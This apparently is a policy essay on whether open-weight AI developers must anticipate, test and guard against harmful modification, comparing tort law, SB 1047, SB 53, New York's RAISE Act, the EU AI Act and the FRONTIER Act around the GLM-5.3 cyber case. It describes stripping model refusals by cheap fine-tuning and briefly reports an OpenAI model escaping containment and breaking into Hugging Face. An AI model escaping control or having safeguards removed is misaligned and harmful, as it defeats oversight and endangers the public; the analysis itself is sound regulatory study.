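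The definition of a substantial modification could also work against developers that anticipate changes carefully. Unless other safety rules set their own threshold, a change is substantial only if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee. It must also create a new hazard, change the existing one or increase the risk. A developer that lists the removal of refusals in its assessment might therefore find it harder to argue that the modifier has become the manufacturer. It would be odd for a worse assessment to leave the developer better off on this point. A court could avoid much of the problem by treating the careful assessment as evidence that the original model was not defective.

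The modifier may also fall outside the directive, which exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This exemption would normally cover a hobbyist who posts an uncensored model for free, and it might cover a university's free release. A company doesn't qualify merely because it charges nothing, since the directive's definition of commercial supply includes free products. A developer that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid service would probably be acting commercially. Some open-weight models also have licences that restrict how people may use them, so they may not count as open-source software.

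### Whether open developers deserve an exemption

Legal scholars disagree about whether American law should treat open developers differently. Choi (2026) argues in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* that it should not, comparing an exemption for open-source AI to charitable immunity, a discredited rule that protected charities from lawsuits. On this view, people who give something to the public still have to take care, even though the gift may be generous and very useful.

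Wu (2026), in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, would exempt non-commercial, fully open-source systems to encourage their development, even though open release may increase misuse. The exemption wouldn't obviously cover a company that publishes weights as part of its business, or one that keeps its training data and code private. Many of the most capable open-weight models come from such companies.

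Choi has the better argument about whether open developers owe any care at all. The Hand formula already counts the benefits of openness as part of the burden of withholding a model. Those benefits add much less to the burden of testing it, so they are a poor reason to excuse a developer from testing a model before release. Wu's concern is more persuasive for volunteers, who might stop publishing harmless models if a single lawsuit could ruin them.

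*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues more broadly against relying on lawsuits, because judges and juries without technical expertise would set the first important standards and developers would face great uncertainty while waiting for them. It also notes that a developer can always apply stronger safety measures to closed weights than to open ones. A jury that used closed models as its standard could therefore find every open release careless. Courts could avoid this by comparing open developers with each other and considering what the public would lose without open weights, but nothing guarantees that a jury would do so.

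Ramakrishnan argues that negligence is the form of tort law best suited to advanced AI, partly because it is flexible enough to cover open releases, stolen weights and a developer's internal use of its models. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, would instead apply negligence, product liability, strict liability or new legislation depending on the setting and the harm. For open weights, this could mean ordinary negligence for a company whose modified medical model gives bad advice, and special legislation for a modified model that helps someone build a weapon.

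*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* also considers the modifier's own duty of care, noting that modifiers may find it easier to foresee the risks they introduce. Such a duty makes sense for identifiable companies, but it offers little to the victim of an anonymous modifier, who may be able to sue only the original developer.

Even then, the threat of a lawsuit may do little to prevent the worst harms. A company worth $1 billion can't pay for $10 billion of damage, so the largest risks affect its decisions less than they should. American victims may also struggle to collect from a developer in China, where many of the leading open-weight models come from. And a developer that retrains its own model to be dangerous, as a test, creates a record that a victim's lawyer can use to prove it foresaw the harm. A company worried mainly about lawsuits might therefore prefer not to run the test,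 though this is risky because courts also consider what it should have known.

Ramakrishnan (2026) concludes in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that liability after the fact is inadequate by itself and in some respects perverse, because society relies so heavily on developers to discover the risks of their own models. Ramakrishnan wants government institutions or credibly neutral outside experts to have the power to ensure in advance that developers investigate those risks properly and reduce them.

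## How legislation has written the duty

In 2024 California nearly enacted a bill that would have required developers to investigate their models before release. The bill contained all four duties: to anticipate modification, test for it, reduce the risk, and withhold the model if too much risk remained. The laws that California and New York have since enacted require much less. The European Union requires more than either state, although much of the detail is in a voluntary code.

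### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. An early draft on the legislative tracker LegiPlex required a developer to decide, before training a model, whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one. The developer had to allow for a margin of safety and for later modifications. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 Wiener SJUD Analysis* explains that a capability counted even if it would appear only after fine-tuning.

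A later draft required "reasonable assurance" instead, and the final bill required reasonable care. The move to reasonable care was a real concession to open-weight developers, because a developer can show that it took sensible precautions even when it can't give much assurance about what strangers will do to its model.

The final bill, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. Before training one, the developer had to write a safety protocol explaining how its tests would assess "the risks associated with post-training modifications", which included fine-tuning, adding tools and removing safeguards. The developer had to take reasonable care to find out whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm,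 such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage.

Before release, the developer also had to take reasonable care to add safeguards to prevent such harm. It could not release the model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable that harm. The bill didn't specify a worst-case fine-tuning test, but a developer planning to publish weights could hardly have assessed the derivatives properly without one.

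Courts would have judged reasonable care partly by the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models. If a violation caused injury, damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the state attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. The attorney general could also have sought damages and court orders. A developer couldn't have used its licence to shift liability to users, because the bill would have voided such terms.

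The bill counted unmodified copies of a covered model as derivatives, along with copies combined with other software and copies modified without fine-tuning. If someone fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, the result became a new covered model and that person became its developer. The law firm Foley took the bill to mean that any copy fine-tuned with less computing remained a derivative, for which the original developer was responsible.

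That was probably the intention, but as written the clause included only fine-tuned copies that had cost more than $10 million. A copy would probably have counted as a derivative if someone had removed its refusals by editing the weights directly, but not if they had done it with a $50 fine-tuning run. The mistake might not have mattered much for testing, since the protocol had to deal with all kinds of post-training modifications, but it could have mattered a great deal in a dispute over whether the developer should have withheld the weights.

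### The dispute and the veto

Open-source developers objected to being responsible for other people's changes and to a requirement that they be able to shut a model down. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote in *Fortune* in August 2024 that no developer could predict every use of its model, and that people would hesitate to build on open models if somebody could switch them off.

Amendments answered some of these complaints. The shutdown requirement in the final bill applied only to copies the developer controlled, not to weights that others had downloaded. The fine-tuning threshold relieved the original developer of responsibility for the largest modifications. The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

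The objection about other people's changes still partly applied, because the original developer remained responsible for taking care over ordinary modifications. However, the bill did not make the developer automatically liable for whatever a modifier did. A developer that had tested thoroughly and found no unreasonable risk would have had a good defence even if somebody later misused the model. Developers had most reason to worry if their tests showed that a modified version was dangerous.

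Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 for other reasons. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) mentions neither open weights nor derivatives. Newsom objected mainly that the bill selected models by their size and cost. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected to applying strict standards to large models even when people used them for basic tasks. He agreed with Wiener that developers must adopt safety protocols and that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

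His point about specialised models is strong for open weights, since a small biology model can be dangerous after retraining and would have fallen far below the threshold. But it supports covering more models. The laws that followed dropped the duty to test large models for modification, and his point gives no reason to do that.

### What California and New York enacted

Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, exactly a year after the veto. The law requires the largest developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and a report with each new frontier model. It doesn't set a level of risk at which they must withhold a model. *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, gives the threshold for these developers as more than $500 million in annual revenue and the maximum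 penalty as $1 million per violation.

New York's legislature had passed a stronger bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. That version required large developers to describe tests of whether their models could be modified in a way that would increase the risk of critical harm. Developers had to put appropriate safeguards in place and keep enough detail about their tests for outsiders to repeat them, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The bill also barred them from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). It therefore contained all four duties, much as SB 1047 had.

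Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argued that this version was the better model for Congress because it gave the public some recourse against a company that released an unreasonably dangerous model. The act lost that advantage when it was rewritten. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it, and signed the new version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

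The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the act's original article and replaced it with one that closely follows SB 53. The new article omits the requirement to test whether a model could be modified to increase the risk, as well as the ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Modification still appears in several places. The definition of "deploy" includes making a model available to others for "modification" or "copying", so it clearly covers publishing weights. A developer's framework must explain when the developer considers one of its own models modified substantially enough to need a new report, and how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes. None of these provisions requires a developer to find out what other people could turn a released model into.

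The act arguably implies a duty to anticipate modification. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that developing or deploying a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in certain kinds of incident. A developer can't honestly assess the risk of publishing weights while ignoring what people predictably do with them. But the developer can decide how to assess that risk, and comparing unmodified models might satisfy the law.

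The contents of a developer's framework matter more, because both states require large developers to follow their own frameworks. The state can fine a company that promises to run a worst-case fine-tuning test before publishing weights and then skips it, but a company that never promised the test breaks no rule by skipping it. This rewards vague frameworks, and the fines are too small to offset that. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while a test like OpenAI's might cost about $2 million.

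New York's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that is already publicly available in similar form, but only if the source is not a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore can't use this exclusion by showing that an existing open model gives the same answers. In effect, legislators chose a baseline closer to web search than to the best available open model, so a release may still count as a catastrophic risk even if it adds almost nothing to what attackers can already download.

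In a memo quoted by DWT, Hochul addressed what an open-weight developer can be expected to know after an incident. She said that a report about a model "modified by an unaffiliated third party" could describe the limits of the developer's knowledge, so she evidently expected developers to report some incidents involving modified versions of their models. The amending bill didn't include her wording, but it requires developers to report critical incidents "pertaining to" their models. It gives victims no new right to sue and preserves developers' right to argue that somebody else was responsible.

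### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act sets heavier duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" than for other general-purpose models. A model is presumed to have systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York, and the European Commission can add other models. Article 55 applies to the model's "provider", the Act's term for the company that puts it on the market, usually the original developer. The provider must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, and assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release and use. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

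Article 55 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention retraining by outsiders, but the Commission's Code of Practice does. Companies that sign the code commit to eliciting their models' capabilities at least as well as the relevant misusers realistically could, and fine-tuning is one of the suggested methods. They must also make their safeguards robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, taking their release strategy into account.

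The reference to release strategy makes the standard much harder to meet for open weights. A company publishing weights can't rely on monitoring or account bans, so it must show that the safeguards left after fine-tuning are sufficient or that the model is acceptable without them. Signatories must also leave a margin of safety when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they must reduce it before going ahead, or restrict or withhold the model. The code therefore includes all four duties.

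Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that the code recognises that open weights are difficult to monitor after release. The code puts more emphasis on safeguards before release, clear documentation and informing downstream users about risks. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show the Commission another adequate way of meeting Article 55 of the Act. It could argue that Article 55 doesn't require adversarial fine-tuning. It is unclear whether the Commission would accept that argument for an open-weight model.

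Under the Act's open-source exemption, providers of freely licensed models with public weights don't have to prepare certain technical documents for regulators and for companies building on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so the developer of a leading open-weight model has the same duties under Article 55 as the developer of a closed one. A company that publishes weights under a licence restricting their use may not qualify for the exemption.

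These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is €300 million, far more than either American state can impose. An order to recall published weights would achieve little, so the Commission's powers are most useful before a release.

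### Bills in Congress

The United States has no federal law imposing any of the four duties. The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act. Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, Democratic Representative Lori Trahan and others proposed it on 23 July 2026 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). They drew it from a broader bill, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

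The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) treats releasing a model's weights as an event that needs its own assessment. Its definition of a "substantial modification" includes a significant change in how a company deploys a model, such as releasing its weights or offering a new way to fine-tune it. A company that had launched a hosted model would have to publish another report, including the results of its risk assessments, before or when it released the weights. This requirement suits staged release because the developer couldn't simply reuse a safety assessment that had assumed it would control the model.

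The bill doesn't require the assessment to include adversarial fine-tuning. A new Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks within 180 days, and could add such a test. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need continuing assessments from a licensed outside organisation. The assessors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, a comparison much like the one courts make in negligence cases.

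The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", but there is no general ban on releasing a model that fails. By default, the order would also cover versions produced by fine-tuning, compression or merging, and later models trained in substantial part on the original's outputs. Violating the order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violator could go to prison for up to ten years.

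This is the broadest treatment of derivatives in any of these texts, but it would be difficult to enforce against people who already had the weights. The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew about it and acted "in concert or participation" with them. That might include a hosting site that kept distributing the weights for the developer, but probably not a stranger who had already downloaded them and retrained them alone.

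The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. That could displace much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The bill would preserve general laws that don't target AI developers, which should include ordinary negligence.

Progress in Congress has been slow. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September and add rules on containing models, after an OpenAI model escaped and broke into Hugging Face (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By 17 September, committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Another bill would encourage people to adopt American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The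 Star, 2026, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*).

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that, under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An order blocking an open-weight model would do little good unless the government won it before the weights were published. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 would have to be reintroduced in the next one.

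| Law or bill | Anticipate | Test | Reduce | Withhold | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes | Yes, including derivatives | Yes, with reasonable care | Yes, if the risk is unreasonable | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% |
| SB 53 | Implied | As the developer's framework provides | As the framework provides | Only if the framework provides for it | $1 million per violation |
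| RAISE Act, June 2025 version | Yes | Yes, including modification | Yes | Yes, if the risk is unreasonable | $10 million, then $30 million |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Implied | As the developer's framework provides | As the framework provides | Only if the framework provides for it | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | Implied; explicit in the code | Yes; the code adds fine-tuning | Yes | Under the code, or by Commission order | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
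| FRONTIER Act (bill) | New assessment when weights are released | Method left to regulators and developers | As the framework provides | By emergency order | $1 million a day; $10 million for defying an order |

### When the modifier becomes responsible

Most of these rules apply only above a certain amount of computing, which can exclude models that matter. OpenAI used 2.1 million processor-hours to train gpt-oss-120b. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, that comes to

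2.1 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations

This is about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. The model in the best-documented worst-case fine-tuning test therefore probably fell outside the European and American rules for the riskiest models, unless the Commission had designated it. Newsom's complaint about size applies to the laws he and Hochul signed as well as the bill he vetoed.

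Computing thresholds also determine when someone who modifies a model takes on the developer's duties. SB 1047 set the threshold at 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which would take about 21 million hours on the same processors and cost roughly $52 million at $2.50 an hour. Its additional condition, that the work cost more than $10 million, would therefore hardly ever have mattered. The attacker OpenAI imagined, with a budget of $1 million, would have needed about 50 times as much to count as a developer under the bill.

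Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a modifier generally becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. If the modifier can't find out that figure, it uses a third of a fixed threshold instead, which is 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and 10²³ for other general-purpose models. For gpt-oss-120b, a third of the original training is 700,000 processor-hours, or about $1.8 million. OpenAI's attacker could use 400,000 hours, which is below the one-third mark.

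Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of this computing. The hobbyists who publish uncensored models, the criminals who use them and the companies that weaken a model by accident would all stay below both thresholds. A modifier that crossed either threshold would probably be a large company, which regulators could identify and which could afford its own tests. The thresholds are therefore a sensible way to spare small businesses from rules written for large developers, but they are a poor guide to danger, because the modifications that need the least computing can expose nearly all of the original model's knowledge.

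California and New York have no comparable rule for passing duties to a modifier. Their laws apply to whoever trains a frontier model, and they count fine-tuning towards the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A company that did a little fine-tuning on somebody else's very large model might arguably meet the definition, since the count includes the original training run. But if its revenue were $500 million or less, it would only have to make basic disclosures, report incidents and be honest about the risks.

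Below the thresholds, the original developer can try to control modifiers through its licence. This may work with companies that have a reputation and assets to protect, but Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Meta's open-weight models were put to Chinese military use despite a licence that prohibited it.

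## Whether the duty amounts to a ban on open weights

Some opponents of SB 1047 feared that nobody could publish a strong model while remaining answerable for other people's changes to it. Their argument has four premises:

1. A developer must judge a model as modifiers could make it.
2. If the modified model would exceed some capability threshold, the developer must reduce the risk before release.
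3. No safeguard inside the weights reliably survives modification.
4. No safeguard around the model survives download.

Therefore, a developer may not openly release a model above the threshold.

The argument overlooks some ways of reducing risk that do not depend on safeguards surviving modification. A developer could make the model less capable of harm to begin with, or delay release until the people it might endanger are better protected. The conclusion also applies only to models above the threshold, so a small translation model would be unaffected, however easily people could retrain it. Whether the duty is a ban in practice therefore depends on where the threshold lies and how soon open models reach it.

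### How far the premises hold

Few people now object to judging a model by what it could be modified to do, and even the AI Alliance asked NIST to recommend suitable fine-tuning before release. It is harder to decide whose modifications should count.

Z.AI's releases show how much the answer matters. The company's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the new model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from post-training, the training that follows pretraining. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) lists the company's scores on ExploitBench, a test of building working attacks on software, as 24.4 for GLM-5.2 and 54.4 for GLM-5.3. GLM-5.2 had been downloadable since June, so GLM-5.3 roughly shows what someone with Z.AI's skill and computing power could have turned it into.

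If developers had to allow for modifiers that capable, Z.AI would have had to treat GLM-5.2 as about as dangerous as GLM-5.3, two months before GLM-5.3's weights came out. That standard seems too broad, since few attackers could do what Z.AI did. But a developer that allows only for hobbyists will underestimate the danger. OpenAI's imagined attacker, with a budget of at least $1 million, is a reasonable compromise if the developer also leaves a margin of safety.

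The most disputed premise is that developers must reduce the risk, which isn't a legal requirement in much of the world. The European code includes this requirement, but the laws of California and New York do not.

Whether the duty amounts to a ban also depends on how its threshold measures risk. If the threshold counts only the risk that a release adds, the duty restrains the first developer to publish a dangerous capability but not those that later match it, so it is closer to a ban on being the first to release such a capability. A threshold for total risk would restrain them all.

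The premise about safeguards inside the weights is true of refusals, which modifiers can easily remove. It is less convincing for biology, where filtering the training data can force an attacker to find and supply the missing knowledge. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, mentions a recent preprint that found no current approach withstands all tampering attacks. But a safeguard doesn't have to withstand every attack to bring the risk below a threshold. To justify a ban, critics would have to show that no safeguard reduces the risk enough, which they probably can for cyberattacks, at least for now.

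The remaining premise, about safeguards around the model, is nearly right. Baptista and Chen report that Z.AI protected GLM-5.3 by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the effects of training are necessarily included in the weights. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, puts the cost of removing the model's safeguards at about $1,200. Vonk usually argues for running models on one's own machine because nobody can then take them away or quietly change them, but acknowledges that the same property makes GLM-5.3 dangerous.

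A fixed threshold would restrict few open models at first and more over time. If regulators had set one in April 2026 at the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, it would have blocked no open model that month. GLM-5.3 came close to that level in August. AISI found that the best open models trail the closed ones by four to seven months in cybersecurity, so several more would probably reach that level within a year. Eventually the threshold would block every leading open model, unless regulators raised it as defences improved.

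### The release of GLM-5.3

Z.AI launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights, saying the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. It gave selected security partners early access and published the weights on 28 August. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had previously given safety publicly as a reason for delaying open weights. Wagner has an interest in the matter, since Concordia AI wrote its framework for open-weight models with Z.AI.

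*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes Z.AI's guardrails as temporary and those of OpenAI and Anthropic as permanent. It notes that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the launch on 17 August by warning about open-weight models whose cyber skills are at or near the state of the art.

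Anthropic published its analysis on 29 September. Vonk reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. In a second test, on 100 tasks involving open-source software, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%. The gaps between the two models are small enough that they could be due to chance. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had scored zero on the second test, and Anthropic took GLM-5.3's improvement on that as a sign that it had crossed a threshold.

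An Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 examine a popular browser for a day, which took less than an hour of the researcher's own time. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3's lax safeguards "significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors". They also accepted that defenders could use the model. They cite a CAISI evaluation from 17 September that had already ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

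When it launched GLM-5.3, Z.AI defended publishing the weights by saying they would help small security teams. But Tse and colleagues, three of whom work for Z.AI, accept that open weights need stricter limits because the developer loses control after release. Z.AI and Anthropic thus agree on most of the premises but disagree about whether GLM-5.3 was too dangerous to publish. Z.AI has not published a limit that would let outsiders check its decision.

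A test score wouldn't be enough to define that limit. Z.AI's 54.4 on ExploitBench and Anthropic's 50 successes in 410 attempts, about 12%, are so far apart that the companies must have scored or run the test differently. noze's *GLM-5.3* describes how much Z.AI's cyber results depend on the setup. Z.AI ran its model inside Claude Code, Anthropic's software for programming agents, at maximum reasoning effort. A regulator would have to specify the tools, the number of attempts and what counts as success, or developers could choose conditions that kept them under the limit.

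The consequences so far don't settle the argument either. Lambert saw little public evidence of change more than a month after the weights came out. A later wave of software flaws, known as "Black October", made him nervous and strained emergency security teams, but he doesn't trace it to GLM-5.3. More disclosures can also be a good sign, since defenders have to find flaws before they can fix them.

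A firm duty to withhold models at the level of Mythos Preview would probably have stopped Z.AI from publishing in August. No disaster followed immediately, which is weak evidence that such a limit would have been too low, because serious attacks can take months to prepare and longer to trace. Z.AI's delay was better than none. Its main weakness was that the company set it at about two weeks without saying what had to be true before it would publish.

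### Three objections to the duty

Critics often run together complaints about the cost of testing, the fear of lawsuits and the number of models that a threshold would stop.

A duty to test isn't a ban, because a developer whose model passes can publish its weights. But if regulators required the same $2 million test of every developer, the cost could amount to a ban for small ones. Regulators could avoid this by accepting a cheap test for weak models and paying for specialist tests when the cheap one raises concern.

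Liability could deter releases of models well below any threshold. A university group that earns nothing from its model might face a 1% chance of a lawsuit that would cost $3 million to defend. Even if the group were certain to win, its expected cost would be $30,000, which could be more than it spent on training. A large company would barely notice that cost. Legislators could reduce this deterrent by protecting developers that ran specified tests, published the results and stayed below a stated limit. The protection would have to lapse if a developer hid a bad result.

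The objection that a threshold would cover the most useful models is the most serious, because better tests or clearer law wouldn't resolve it. It applies mainly to cybersecurity, where the dangerous skill may be part of what customers want.

GLM-5.3 improved at programming and hacking at the same time. According to KIberblick, its score on Terminal Bench 3.0, a test of how well agents use a command line, rose from 4.6 to 28.3, while its ExploitBench score more than doubled. Z.AI describes the hacking ability as "emergent" and says that it developed faster than expected. KrASIA, a business news site, reports that Z.AI had expanded reinforcement learning and trained the model on longer and more varied software projects, rather than building a dedicated cybersecurity model. If this training fully explains the hacking ability, any developer that builds an equally good programming agent may cross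 the threshold by accident.

Axios, however, reports that Z.AI trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. If so, the company could have left that training out, though nobody outside it knows how much difference this would have made. Z.AI could help settle this by training a version without the cyber tasks and publishing its programming and hacking scores. If hacking ability fell sharply while programming ability stayed about the same, critics would have much less reason to say that a cyber threshold necessarily blocks useful models.

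### The case for openness and the case for restraint

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restrictions on open weights shift risk elsewhere rather than remove it. If people can't get a model openly, some will turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers or unapproved software, and nobody can monitor what they do there. Countries that can't train their own models would also become more dependent on a few foreign companies. Gomes cites a study that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the processors used for AI.

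This argument is stronger against broad restrictions than against a high threshold. The models that Gomes expects poorer countries to adapt are mostly small enough to run on conventional servers. Today, a threshold aimed at the most dangerous models would leave nearly all of them available, though it would become more restrictive as small models improved.

Gomes also points out that hosted models have the same problem. In one experiment, researchers weakened the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. This supports extending the duty to companies that sell fine-tuning, but the two cases still differ because a hosted provider can withdraw the modified model.

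Nvidia and Meta signed the 2026 open letter on the economic benefits of open weights, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants the United States to develop more open models. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, quoted in *Media Monitor*, thinks the clearest argument for openness is that it prevents mass concentration of power. A threshold conflicts directly with this benefit, because if the public can download only second-rate models, the companies with the best ones keep much of their power.

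Other defenders of openness compare open models to Linux, the free operating system whose flaws a large community finds and repairs. Outsiders do find problems in open models, but repairing them is harder. A developer who replaces faulty code can expect honest users to install the update, but can't repair a model's refusals in a way that stops a criminal from removing them again.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours a more cautious approach than Huang's. The best argument for caution is that developers can release a model's weights later but can't recall them once they are public. Waiting delays the model's benefits to the public, whereas a mistaken release could cause harm for years. Özcan and colleagues add that governments might learn that a model was too dangerous only after somebody had misused it. Even so, Anthropic's leaked draft bill would not have banned open weights.

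This argument also has a limit, because a developer can nearly always learn more by waiting. It cannot decide when to publish on caution alone, so someone has to decide how much evidence is enough.

Özcan and colleagues would let developers release a model more openly the safer it has been shown to be, using thresholds and test methods that government AI institutes help to develop. Thinking Machines Lab considers whether the model is safe and whether the world is ready for it, then recommends "the most open option the evidence supports". Under this approach, a developer could release a model next year that it withheld today, because software makers had since fixed the flaws in their products. The rule could turn many bans into delays, but it still needs a threshold, and the company acknowledges that it hasn't worked out all the steps.

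All these companies have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Anthropic loses customers if a free model is nearly as good as Claude. Thinking Machines Lab sells fine-tuning of open models, and KrASIA calls cybersecurity a new selling point for Z.AI. Özcan and colleagues note that a company may also publish weights to push down the price of a rival's product or to increase demand for its own services. OpenAI signed the letter in favour of open weights and published gpt-oss, yet its president warned against strong open cyber models when a competitor released one. These interests are a reason to give more weight to results that outsiders can repeat, though they don't show that any of the companies is wrong.

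### Ways to avoid a ban

Filtering some kinds of biological knowledge out of the training data keeps a model below the threshold, so in those cases the duty does not amount to a ban on open weights. The developer must also test whether an attacker can train the missing knowledge back in, because without that test it has not shown that the model stays below the threshold after modification.

Staged release can be used in more cases, but the developer has to use the time before the last stage, when anyone can download the weights. The original problem returns at that point unless, for example, software makers have fixed the flaws that the model found, or better tests have shown that the model is less dangerous than its developer feared.

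Suppose that a hosted model reveals flaws in thousands of systems, and that owners fix half of the remaining ones every 60 days. The share fixed after t days is

1 − 0.5^(t/60)

This is 15% after two weeks and 88% after six months. Real repairs are less regular, and the model will keep finding new flaws, but a delay of months is much more useful to defenders than one of weeks. Thinking Machines Lab suggests monitored access, hosted fine-tuning and vetting defenders as intermediate stages. It also warns that each stage gives more people a chance to misuse the model, and that the stages must move quickly enough for what defenders learn to remain relevant.

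Vetted downloads would give the weights only to approved organisations, such as universities and security companies, under contract. This preserves privacy and research access for those organisations. The weakness is that one leak makes the model public. If each of ten recipients has a 1% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 10%. With 200 recipients it is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

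In 2023, Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but a copy was circulating publicly within about a week. Limiting access this way could work for a dozen well-secured laboratories but not as a substitute for general release.

A developer can also publish a weaker model and offer the stronger one only as a hosted service, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss and o3. Many hospitals, schools and small companies don't need the model that is best at hacking. But if the two models share a base, a capable modifier may be able to close much of the gap between them, as Z.AI did between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. The developer should therefore test the weaker model after retraining it, rather than assume its lower score will last.

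Stronger public defences reduce the harm a given model can do, so they could justify a higher threshold. For cyberattacks this means finding and fixing flaws faster. For biology it could mean better screening of synthetic DNA orders. Developers can help by warning software makers early and giving defenders free access, but they can't install updates on every hospital's computers. A developer shouldn't count a defence until people are using it.

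Gomes proposes building oversight into hardware, such as chips that can prove what kind of training they have run or block large unauthorised jobs. This might eventually help with large retraining runs. It would do little to stop people from removing a model's refusals, because any limit low enough to block a job costing a few dollars would also block ordinary research. Gomes acknowledges that older chips without the feature would remain in use for years.

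### If developers elsewhere ignore the duty

Countries impose very different duties on developers. In a July 2025 comparison, Özcan and colleagues found that China's rules for generative AI focused more on content control, intellectual property and users' rights than on the dangers of advanced models. Britain had a government testing institute but no law aimed at open weights. A declaration from an international summit in Paris that February endorsed open-source AI for the public. It had 64 signatories, but the United States and Britain did not sign.

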